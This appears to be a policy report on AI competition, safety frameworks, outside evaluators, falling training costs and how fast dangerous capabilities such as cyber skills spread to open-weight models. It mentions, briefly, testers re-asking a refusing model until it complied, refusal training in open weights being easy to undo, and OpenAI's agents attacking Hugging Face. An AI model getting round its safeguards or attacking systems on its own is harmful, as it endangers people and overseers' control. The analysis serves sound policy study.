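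Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." He wants to show by example that responsible practices are possible and to spread them through market forces. But in the same essay he rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic can rely on its example to influence other American companies, but its position also depends on staying ahead of China.

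He also accepts that there is a tension. The race to the top works better for the leading company, because it can pull the others upward with more force, but being ahead "also accelerates the field." According to a footnote, the method still works for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully.

Mowshowitz bases his objection on these admissions. He thinks Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practice, and drawing its competitors into both. This might be a good trade if the best of these practices were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". Anthropic also does not need to lead, since a company can set an example from second place or a tie for first.

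His point about the standard is stronger. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's grades, if every developer rose to Anthropic's level, they would all have a D+ for their plans to control AI far more capable than people. The benefit of second place is less clear. In the version of the model where everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader can be only as careful as its distance from the runner-up allows. A close second therefore puts nearly as much pressure on the race as a narrow leader does. To relieve that pressure, a company would have to fall well behind, and fewer people would then follow its example if Amodei is right.

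### How the race began

Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the AI safety movement, published an uncomfortable history of the field when GPT-3 was still OpenAI's best-known language model. In its account, the people who started the most capable laboratories did so because they worried about AI. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, was a very early advocate of AI safety. The post speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather all the talent in one place under careful leaders, so that nobody would need to hurry. OpenAI's founders then set up a competitor, which probably started a race, and some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to create Anthropic.

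At each step, the founders had reasons to think they were more careful than the people already in the field, and the number of competitors grew. The three companies' researchers have produced a great deal of safety work. But DeepMind's plan to avoid a race could succeed only if nobody else with the same worries started another laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues identify merging teams as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, but the safety movement created new ones instead.

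The post nevertheless argued against a campaign targeting these companies, because it would mostly hurt firms that could be shamed and would hand the lead to those just behind them, such as Facebook, which cared less. It compared OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 with Facebook reaching it in 2044, but conceded that the dates were made up and that a delay of 30 years might change which was preferable. This is a good argument for keeping careful companies that already exist. It is a much weaker argument for founding another, because the new company might reduce a careful developer's lead as easily as a careless one's.

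Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 because, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. The race began anyway about three months later, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and set off a frenzy of investment. TIME estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, but that "it's not totally clear-cut."

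If Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint postponed the frenzy by about three months. That is close to full replacement, and it shows how little a single company can delay when a competitor has a similar product nearly ready. But the episode is a poor test of the race to the top, because Anthropic was then a startup of roughly 50 people and most outsiders didn't know about its decision, so they couldn't have followed it. The decision did help the company later, because many people concerned about AI safety took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money and fame, and Amodei says such a reputation attracts recruits.

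Anthropic had hoped not to start a race. It joined one that was already under way, and with Claude 3 it set the pace, at least briefly.

### The spread of safety frameworks

The best-known success of the race to the top is the safety framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls it the first of its kind. Amodei told TIME he hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar promises and eventually inspire binding regulation.

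OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others published similar frameworks after Anthropic did. This does not prove that they copied Anthropic, since governments, customers or their own researchers might have persuaded them. But a rival with no interest in Anthropic's example would have had little reason to adopt such a similar design. The hope for regulation also came partly true, because California now requires large developers to have a safety framework.

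The strictest promises did not last as well as the format. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic divided safeguards into levels and promised to define level four before reaching level three. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level-three safeguards, after tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete found that Anthropic had not yet published the full definition of level four. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy contained thresholds for level four, but the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests included in the original promise.

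By early 2026 OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival did, and Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. If a respected company's strict promise puts pressure on its competitors, weakening that promise gives them an excuse to weaken their own.

Developers can also copy a careful leader's safety practices in form only. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that developers now publish, which sometimes contain facts embarrassing to the company. But he does not see how to write a requirement for such reports that would stop xAI or Meta from complying on paper while ignoring its purpose, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could do the same if they chose. A few employees can write a safety framework in some months. It is harder to obey the framework when a competitor is about to release a stronger model, and there is little reason so far to think that other developers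 have copied that practice.

### What the embedded evaluators got

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support for Amodei's proposals. The same month, several companies signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

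This is the clearest case of one company following another's example. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, quickly and publicly matched a specific promise of Anthropic's. But OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, so it had other reasons to show that it accepted outside scrutiny.

Delivering the access took longer. Evaluators need to see a company's secrets to judge its risks, but the company fears that those secrets will leak. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story from October 15, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to one person familiar with the talks, Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before its agreement with Anthropic became public, METR had called for private interviews with staff, prompt publication,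 and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Bargaining by the evaluators, as well as competition between the companies, probably improved the terms.

Under the agreement, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

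Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

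Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries some of the experts Reuters consulted. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back, or to be invited by other developers, has a reason to soften its criticism.

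The small number of evaluators is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and to leave some things unread. Krell's firm works in AI security, so he has an interest in recommending more of it, but Anthropic's size supports his point. In September it had about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each evaluator.

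Even so, six people with this access can check things that no outsider could check before. The case suggests that a prominent company can get a rival to adopt a fairly undemanding practice within days. It took weeks of argument to decide what the practice would involve.

### After the delay of November 2026

It is harder to ask competitors to copy a delay in training, because they may lose their position. When Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, the other leading developers were pursuing different plans.

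Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei wants the law to limit this use of AI to build better AI. Google DeepMind could not have been reacting to an essay that had not yet come out, but its claim gives a reason to go faster, and Anthropic's example has to compete with that. Anthropic itself had said a few weeks earlier that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

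On the day Anthropic published its essay, OpenAI published a statement proposing that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

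OpenAI argues that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. In the racing model, too, each team would be better off if all kept complete safety, but a team that did so alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams as a way to avoid this problem. But a shared limit requires developers to reveal how capable their models are, and OpenAI has started to publish its perplexity scores. In the model, knowing rivals' capabilities makes a hostile race more dangerous. It would be safer for companies to reveal their precautions as well, so that a cautious developer could see that its rival was also being cautious. Embedded evaluators could supply that information if they worked at every leading company.

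OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, two months before Anthropic announced its delay. It did so after its own agents had caused trouble, so this is not a simple case of one company leading and the other following. The two pauses do support Mowshowitz's view that a company need not be the sole leader to set an example. But if OpenAI is careful again, it will be hard to credit Anthropic, because OpenAI has had plenty of reasons of its own. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* adds that OpenAI still wants developers to compete while they work on common standards, partly to stop one company from dominating the industry.

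Governments have done little to reduce the hostility. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In the model's terms, he was claiming that *e* is close to 1. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the same call as an attempt to curb China's AI through technological barriers and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's plan combines safety talks with China and continued export controls, so Chinese developers have some reason to see it as a way of keeping them behind. Anthropic's example is unlikely to persuade them to slow down.

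Amodei does not seem to be relying on Chinese developers to slow down too. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, Anthropic would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead in a six-week delay. It would still be ahead after one such delay, but at the lower estimate, four would use up the lead.

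## How falling training costs spread a capability

A capability can spread even if the leading developer never changes, because training a model to a given level costs less every year and more developers can afford it. Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind is about who leads, so it doesn't measure this spread. Falling costs limit how long a careful developer's hold can last, and the fourth premise of Anthropic's argument is that this hold lasts long enough to matter.

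### Why the cost of a fixed ability falls

Training gets cheaper because a dollar buys more compute each year and because developers find ways to get the same result from less compute. The two gains multiply, so if a dollar buys twice as much compute and a new method needs a third as much, the cost falls to a sixth of what it was.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives several examples of falling training costs. Training a program to correctly label 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

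They also cite separate estimates for each trend. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years, a gain of roughly 1.4 times a year. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, which is a gain of about 2.5 times a year. The two gains multiply to about 3.6 times a year, close to the average of 3.8 in the ImageNet example.

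If the cost falls by the same factor *g* every year, the cost after *t* years is

cost(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

where *C*₀ is the cost at the start. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today. If *g* is 3, the same capability will cost $333 million in a year and $111 million in two. To find when the cost reaches some lower figure, divide the logarithm of the total fall by the logarithm of *g*. A fall from $1 billion to $1 million is a factor of 1,000, so the time is log 1,000 / log *g*.

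| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time to fall from $1 billion to $1 million | Time if chips also improve 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

Many small companies and some criminal groups could raise a million dollars. Better chips bring training costs down to that level a year and a half sooner at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, but less than two months sooner at the fastest.

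### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

The rate of three times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and mainly concerns pretraining. The sixfold rate comes from a December 2025 paper by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes the paper by Ho and colleagues as the canonical work on the subject, and gives an estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

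The figures differ partly because MIRI counts post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. These stages improved a great deal after Ho and colleagues' data ended. MIRI also measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. This is the right thing to measure for the spread of dangerous capabilities, since a follower only has to repeat what someone else has done.

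The upper end of MIRI's range is doubtful. On LessWrong, a reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calculated that the data for three of the ability levels implied that costs fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year. The reader thought this was a reasonable or slightly high estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given test score falls, but that it overstated algorithmic progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on public tests. Newer models also do more of their reasoning while answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. MIRI's author replied that a new training technique counts as algorithmic progress, but accepted that the extra cost of answering might make some comparisons unfair.

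Almost all the evidence suggests that training efficiency grows severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. But the data are thin, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, abilities may spread less evenly than the formula implies, because companies can keep carefully prepared datasets to themselves, unlike published algorithms, which any developer can use.

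Small developers may also gain less than large ones from the same discovery. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and some advances show their value only in very large training runs. The rate at which costs fall for large runs may therefore overstate how fast they fall for a developer with a million dollars.

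### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training benefits leading developers as well as followers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance over time, from a performance effect, where the same budget buys higher performance. The company that spends the most also benefits from the performance effect, so it can keep its lead while its older capabilities spread to other developers.

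They illustrate this with three kinds of developer. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary developer has a substantial budget but doesn't try to lead, and an individual or academic group has very little money. At first, none of them can train a model with a new "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary developer, and finally the individual or academic group. By then the other two have moved on to much stronger models.

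As a hypothetical example, suppose Capability X costs $6 billion to train at the start and the cost falls by a factor of six each year. The large investor, with $1 billion to spend, can afford it after one year, the secondary developer, with $50 million, after 2.7 years, and the individual, with $100,000, after 6.1 years. When the secondary developer can afford it, the large investor's $1 billion buys as much training as $120 billion would have bought at the start.

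In this example, the large investor is the only holder of Capability X for 20 months. In general, if a leader spends *R* times as much as a follower, the follower reaches the same capability log *R* / log *g* years later, where *g* is the yearly gain. Each doubling of *R* adds about 4.6 months to this delay when the gain is six times a year, but two months when it is 60 times a year. Faster progress therefore shortens the time a leader holds each capability alone, while also bringing its next capability sooner.

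Leading developers have also been raising their budgets. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than 20 times as much as GPT-3. The biggest companies also keep their best methods secret, and some design their own chips. All of this lengthens their lead. But the lead shrinks where performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on one now hardly improves it.

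Something similar could happen with a dangerous capability, even if AI in general never reaches a ceiling. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs only a model good enough for that purpose, and a better model elsewhere does not make his less useful. The better model helps only if its holder can use it for defence. In computer security, defenders with a stronger model might find and fix flaws before attackers with a weaker one can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

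### How far behind open-weight models are

Comparing budgets with training costs shows when a follower could afford to develop a capability. To see when followers actually develop it, researchers track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. This open-weight lag is the best available measure of how soon a capability becomes free to download.

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines results from many tests. It repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method favors the open model by counting close scores as a match. If the open model had to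 score strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

Two other measurements from late 2026 are similar. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, based on how long a task they can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. Mozilla also calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which is hard to believe when their developers are mostly following the developers of closed models. Epoch AI's figures don't suggest such a trend, since its estimate of the gap rose from three months to four.

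Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps are measured between releases, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

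Measuring the lag on the day an open model appears makes a closed developer's lead look shorter than it is, because open releases come at intervals and the gap grows between them. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B just 71 days behind at its release in 2024, meaning that closed models had only recently reached its level. But Llama was also the first open model to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that this took more than a year. Counting forward from a closed model's release until an open model matches it gives defenders a better measure of how long they have to prepare.

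Public tests probably understate the lag too. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. A comparison in *How far behind are open models* suggests that the lag is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four. Private tests may overstate the lag somewhat, because people who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies may not run the models as well as the developers do.

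### The lag in cyber ability

The abilities that could cause mass harm matter more here than general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one of these, cyber ability, in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were problems that a data analyst might solve, and the hardest eight normally require more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second was a simulated attack on a company's network. The largest simulation that AISI describes has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours.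 Each model tried it ten times.

GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. It got as far on the simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the attack. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It regards the simulated attack as weaker evidence, because AISI has fewer simulations than tasks and a model may stall because of either poor planning or poor hacking.

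The open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, so they asked again until it complied.

AISI warns against projecting its result forward. Open developers matched the closed models of February, but that does not show they can match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

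The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber ability of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index from Epoch AI and found that the best open model by then, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

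| Period or date | What the tests measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Most of 2025 | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months |
| January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
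| December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The lag in cyber ability has usually been longer than the lag in general ability, and the October figure does not show it still shrinking after July. But the measurements use different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. A closed developer can apparently expect to keep a new ability to itself for three to ten months.

### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

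The wait can be shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with an index score of 142.0 and an estimated training compute of 33 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Three months later, DeepSeek published a new version of its open-weight model R1, which Epoch lists with a score of 142.2 and an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the compute.

If better algorithms alone had made that possible, it would have taken 14 months with efficiency improving sixfold a year, and six months even with efficiency improving sixtyfold. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence, and the compute figures are estimates. DeepSeek may have been more efficient than Anthropic from the start, or its model may be weaker than its test scores suggest. Followers also have cheaper ways to gain an ability than inventing better algorithms or waiting for someone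 else to publish them.

Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, is one way training costs fall. The weaker model can learn directly from good solutions the stronger one has already found, instead of finding them by trial and error. The developer still needs a fairly capable model to start with and enough access to the stronger one to collect its answers.

People disagree about how much distillation explains. Amodei considers it a powerful shortcut. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models in his newsletter Interconnects, thinks it has helped those models keep up on important tests, but not necessarily by much (*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, April 2026). If Amodei is right, a careful developer that sells access to its best model also helps others copy it, which shortens the time it holds the capability alone.

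Developers have few ways to stop others from distilling their models. Within a week of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models illicitly, and hinted at bans and sanctions. But lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, so the American companies complain of broken terms of service instead, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade report from @IT. A developer can close the accounts it catches, but the account holders keep the answers they have already collected.

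Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper still, because someone else has already paid for the original training. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would also avoid the wait for an open one.

| Route to the ability | What it requires | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Compute, data and skilled staff | The full cost, which falls every year |
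| Distillation | A fairly capable model and many answers from a stronger one | Access to the stronger model |
| Adapting open weights | A download and some further training | The ability of the best open-weight model |

A closed developer's hold on a capability ends once another developer that is able and willing to publish the weights catches up. It makes little difference when everyone else could have afforded the training. If training costs fall sixfold each year, a $1 billion capability takes 3.9 years to become affordable to someone with $1 million. But a company with $100 million could train it from scratch after 1.3 years, and sooner with distillation. If that company publishes the weights, the person with $1 million has the capability the same day.

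The short lags of recent years therefore depend on a handful of companies that give away expensive models and may not always do so. Few of them have a clear way to earn back the cost, according to a RedMonk analysis reported by @IT. Meta published its Llama models but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest open model. Developers also tend to wait longer than they used to before publishing the weights of a model they have announced. The Chinese government and firms such as Nvidia push for continued publication. The government supports several of these companies through a fund of about $8 billion, and Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. If all the companies stopped publishing, the lag could grow from months to years for anyone who cannot train a large model.

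### What stays expensive

Someone who has the weights of a large model may still be unable to run it. Lambert guessed in April that Claude Mythos might have around eight trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The largest open models then had about one trillion. He estimated that running an eight-trillion-parameter model would take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might still be slow. He asked readers not to base policy on these figures.

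Kimi K3's hardware requirements are better known. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most people who have it cannot run it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

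Lambert concluded that a model like Mythos would give the best attackers better tools but would not arm every teenager who has internet access. His estimate that the model would cost $10,000 a day to run only partly supports this. A week would cost an attacker $70,000, which is more than most teenagers could pay but a tiny fraction of the billion dollars the model might cost to train. A state could easily afford it, and so could a criminal group that makes millions from extortion.

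An attacker also does not have to rent the whole set of chips, because hosting companies run open models for many customers at once and charge each only for what they use. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hosting companies could watch for misuse and refuse service, but customers can switch hosts or pay more to run the model privately. In late October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

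By then Lambert was less sure of his position. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light that month, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He also saw signs that the defence was working, since more people than ever were repairing software.

Data may be a more lasting obstacle than running costs. In 2023 Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers could run out of high-quality text by 2026. Models have kept improving through 2026, so any shortage has not stopped progress. Better algorithms can also learn more from the same data. But a company with valuable data nobody else has could stay ahead even if compute became almost free. This is more likely in specialised fields than in general language, where developers can draw on the public internet.

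Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed, adds another cost. Because it takes so many attempts, a model that is expensive to run is also expensive to train this way. Someone also has to build the tasks and a reliable way to mark them. That is fairly easy for programming, where a computer can check whether the code works, and much harder for medicine or law. Lambert guesses that most cyber skill comes from being extremely good at programming, which developers can improve with public code. He therefore expects open models to stay closer to the frontier in cyber skill than in other fields. The measurements so far don't support him, because they mostly show open models lagging further behind in cyber skill than in general capability.

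Cheaper compute does not make skilled people cheaper. Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs are difficult engineering projects, and that owning enough chips does not guarantee a good model. Suppose a training run needs 20 engineers who earn $500,000 a year each. If the compute costs $1 billion, their $10 million in salaries adds only 1%. If the compute cost falls to $1 million, the salaries are ten times the compute cost, and the total cost has fallen by a factor of about 90 rather than 1,000. A small group could instead adapt an open model, which takes much less expertise. Employees who change companies also bring their knowledge with them, and Pilz and colleagues thought this had become one of the main ways in which secret methods spread.

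### Small models

The cost of running a model with a given ability also falls. In early 2023 OpenAI charged $120 for a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of GPT-4's answers. Its later GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests, cost about one-fifteenth as much (Puri 2026, *Small models, big threats*). Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

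Puri, a researcher at RAND, recorded the size of more than 5,000 open models and their scores on six standard tests. The size needed for an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. Training costs did not necessarily fall as much, because developers often improve a small model by training it on far more data. A model that is cheap to run may therefore have been expensive to train. Size is the relevant measure for someone who only wants to download and use a model.

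He then asked what harm an attacker could do with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of Kimi K3. He took real cases, including an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and a fraud that cost companies millions of dollars, and broke each into the text, images and audio it would need. He measured how much computing each piece took and estimated that ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip, would be enough for any of the campaigns. Such a system costs a few thousand dollars second-hand.

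This shows the computing is affordable, but not that small models are good enough to carry out the campaigns. Puri admits that nobody has fully proved they are, and that developers may have tuned models to do well on tests without making them much more useful. But some other studies he cites suggest that small models can deceive people. Open models with only seven billion parameters were more persuasive on political topics than a human control group, and people recognised fake images from an even smaller model only about 60 percent of the time.

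Fraud and disinformation on this scale are serious, but they are not the mass harm that Anthropic gives as its reason for staying at the frontier. The most dangerous cyber abilities have appeared first in the best models, which are still far too large for a home computer. If the lag of a year or less that Epoch AI found also applies to those abilities, attackers will be able to use them at home, where no hosting company can see what they do.

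Some important biology models may never have been expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. They think similar specialised tools could be important in developing biological weapons. Frontier developers have no special control over such tools, because a university or a small company can already afford to train them.

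## What withholding a dangerous model achieves, and how long access can be limited

If many developers will eventually be able to afford to build a dangerous capability, a company that withholds it can only delay its spread. The value of that delay depends on what other people do in the meantime.

### The adaptation period

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, called this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). This report calls it the adaptation period. It starts when a dangerous capability first appears and ends when that capability becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences.

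Toner thinks it is a mistake to conclude that governments must keep dangerous AI models from spreading indefinitely, though she accepts most of the usual case for secrecy. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that terrorists would try, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people.

Her reason is that a policy can target either the frontier, where few companies can afford to compete, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. A policy against a fixed capability has to cover every system that has it, and there are more of these systems each year as training gets cheaper.

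Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, and the uranium needs less enrichment. At first inspectors could watch a few large plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and catch less. Toner thinks AI develops this way, although real nuclear technology did not.

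Toner was answering AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They had proposed that governments track advanced chips, companies lock down model weights, and developers build in safeguards against misuse. They would treat chips much like enriched uranium and want states to agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They do not expect companies to keep out the best foreign spies, so their plan is meant to stop terrorists. Their best argument is that attackers have a lasting advantage in some fields, which Amodei also fears is true of biology.

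The two sides disagree mainly about how much defenders can achieve. If defenders can finish their work in six months, a six-month delay may prevent most of the harm. If there is no good defence, the delay only postpones the attack, and denying access for as long as possible becomes much more tempting, however much surveillance that requires. Toner concedes that her strategy could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also supports limited efforts to slow the spread, and finds that many people who talk about nonproliferation really want a delay of only a year or two.

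Defenders can also gain time by starting earlier. Suppose an open-weight copy appears five months after the first dangerous model. If tests on weaker models give a clear warning three months before the dangerous model appears, defenders have eight months instead of five. Toner thought this warning had already come for known diseases, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create them.

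### Claude Mythos Preview

The best test of these ideas so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and developing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning.

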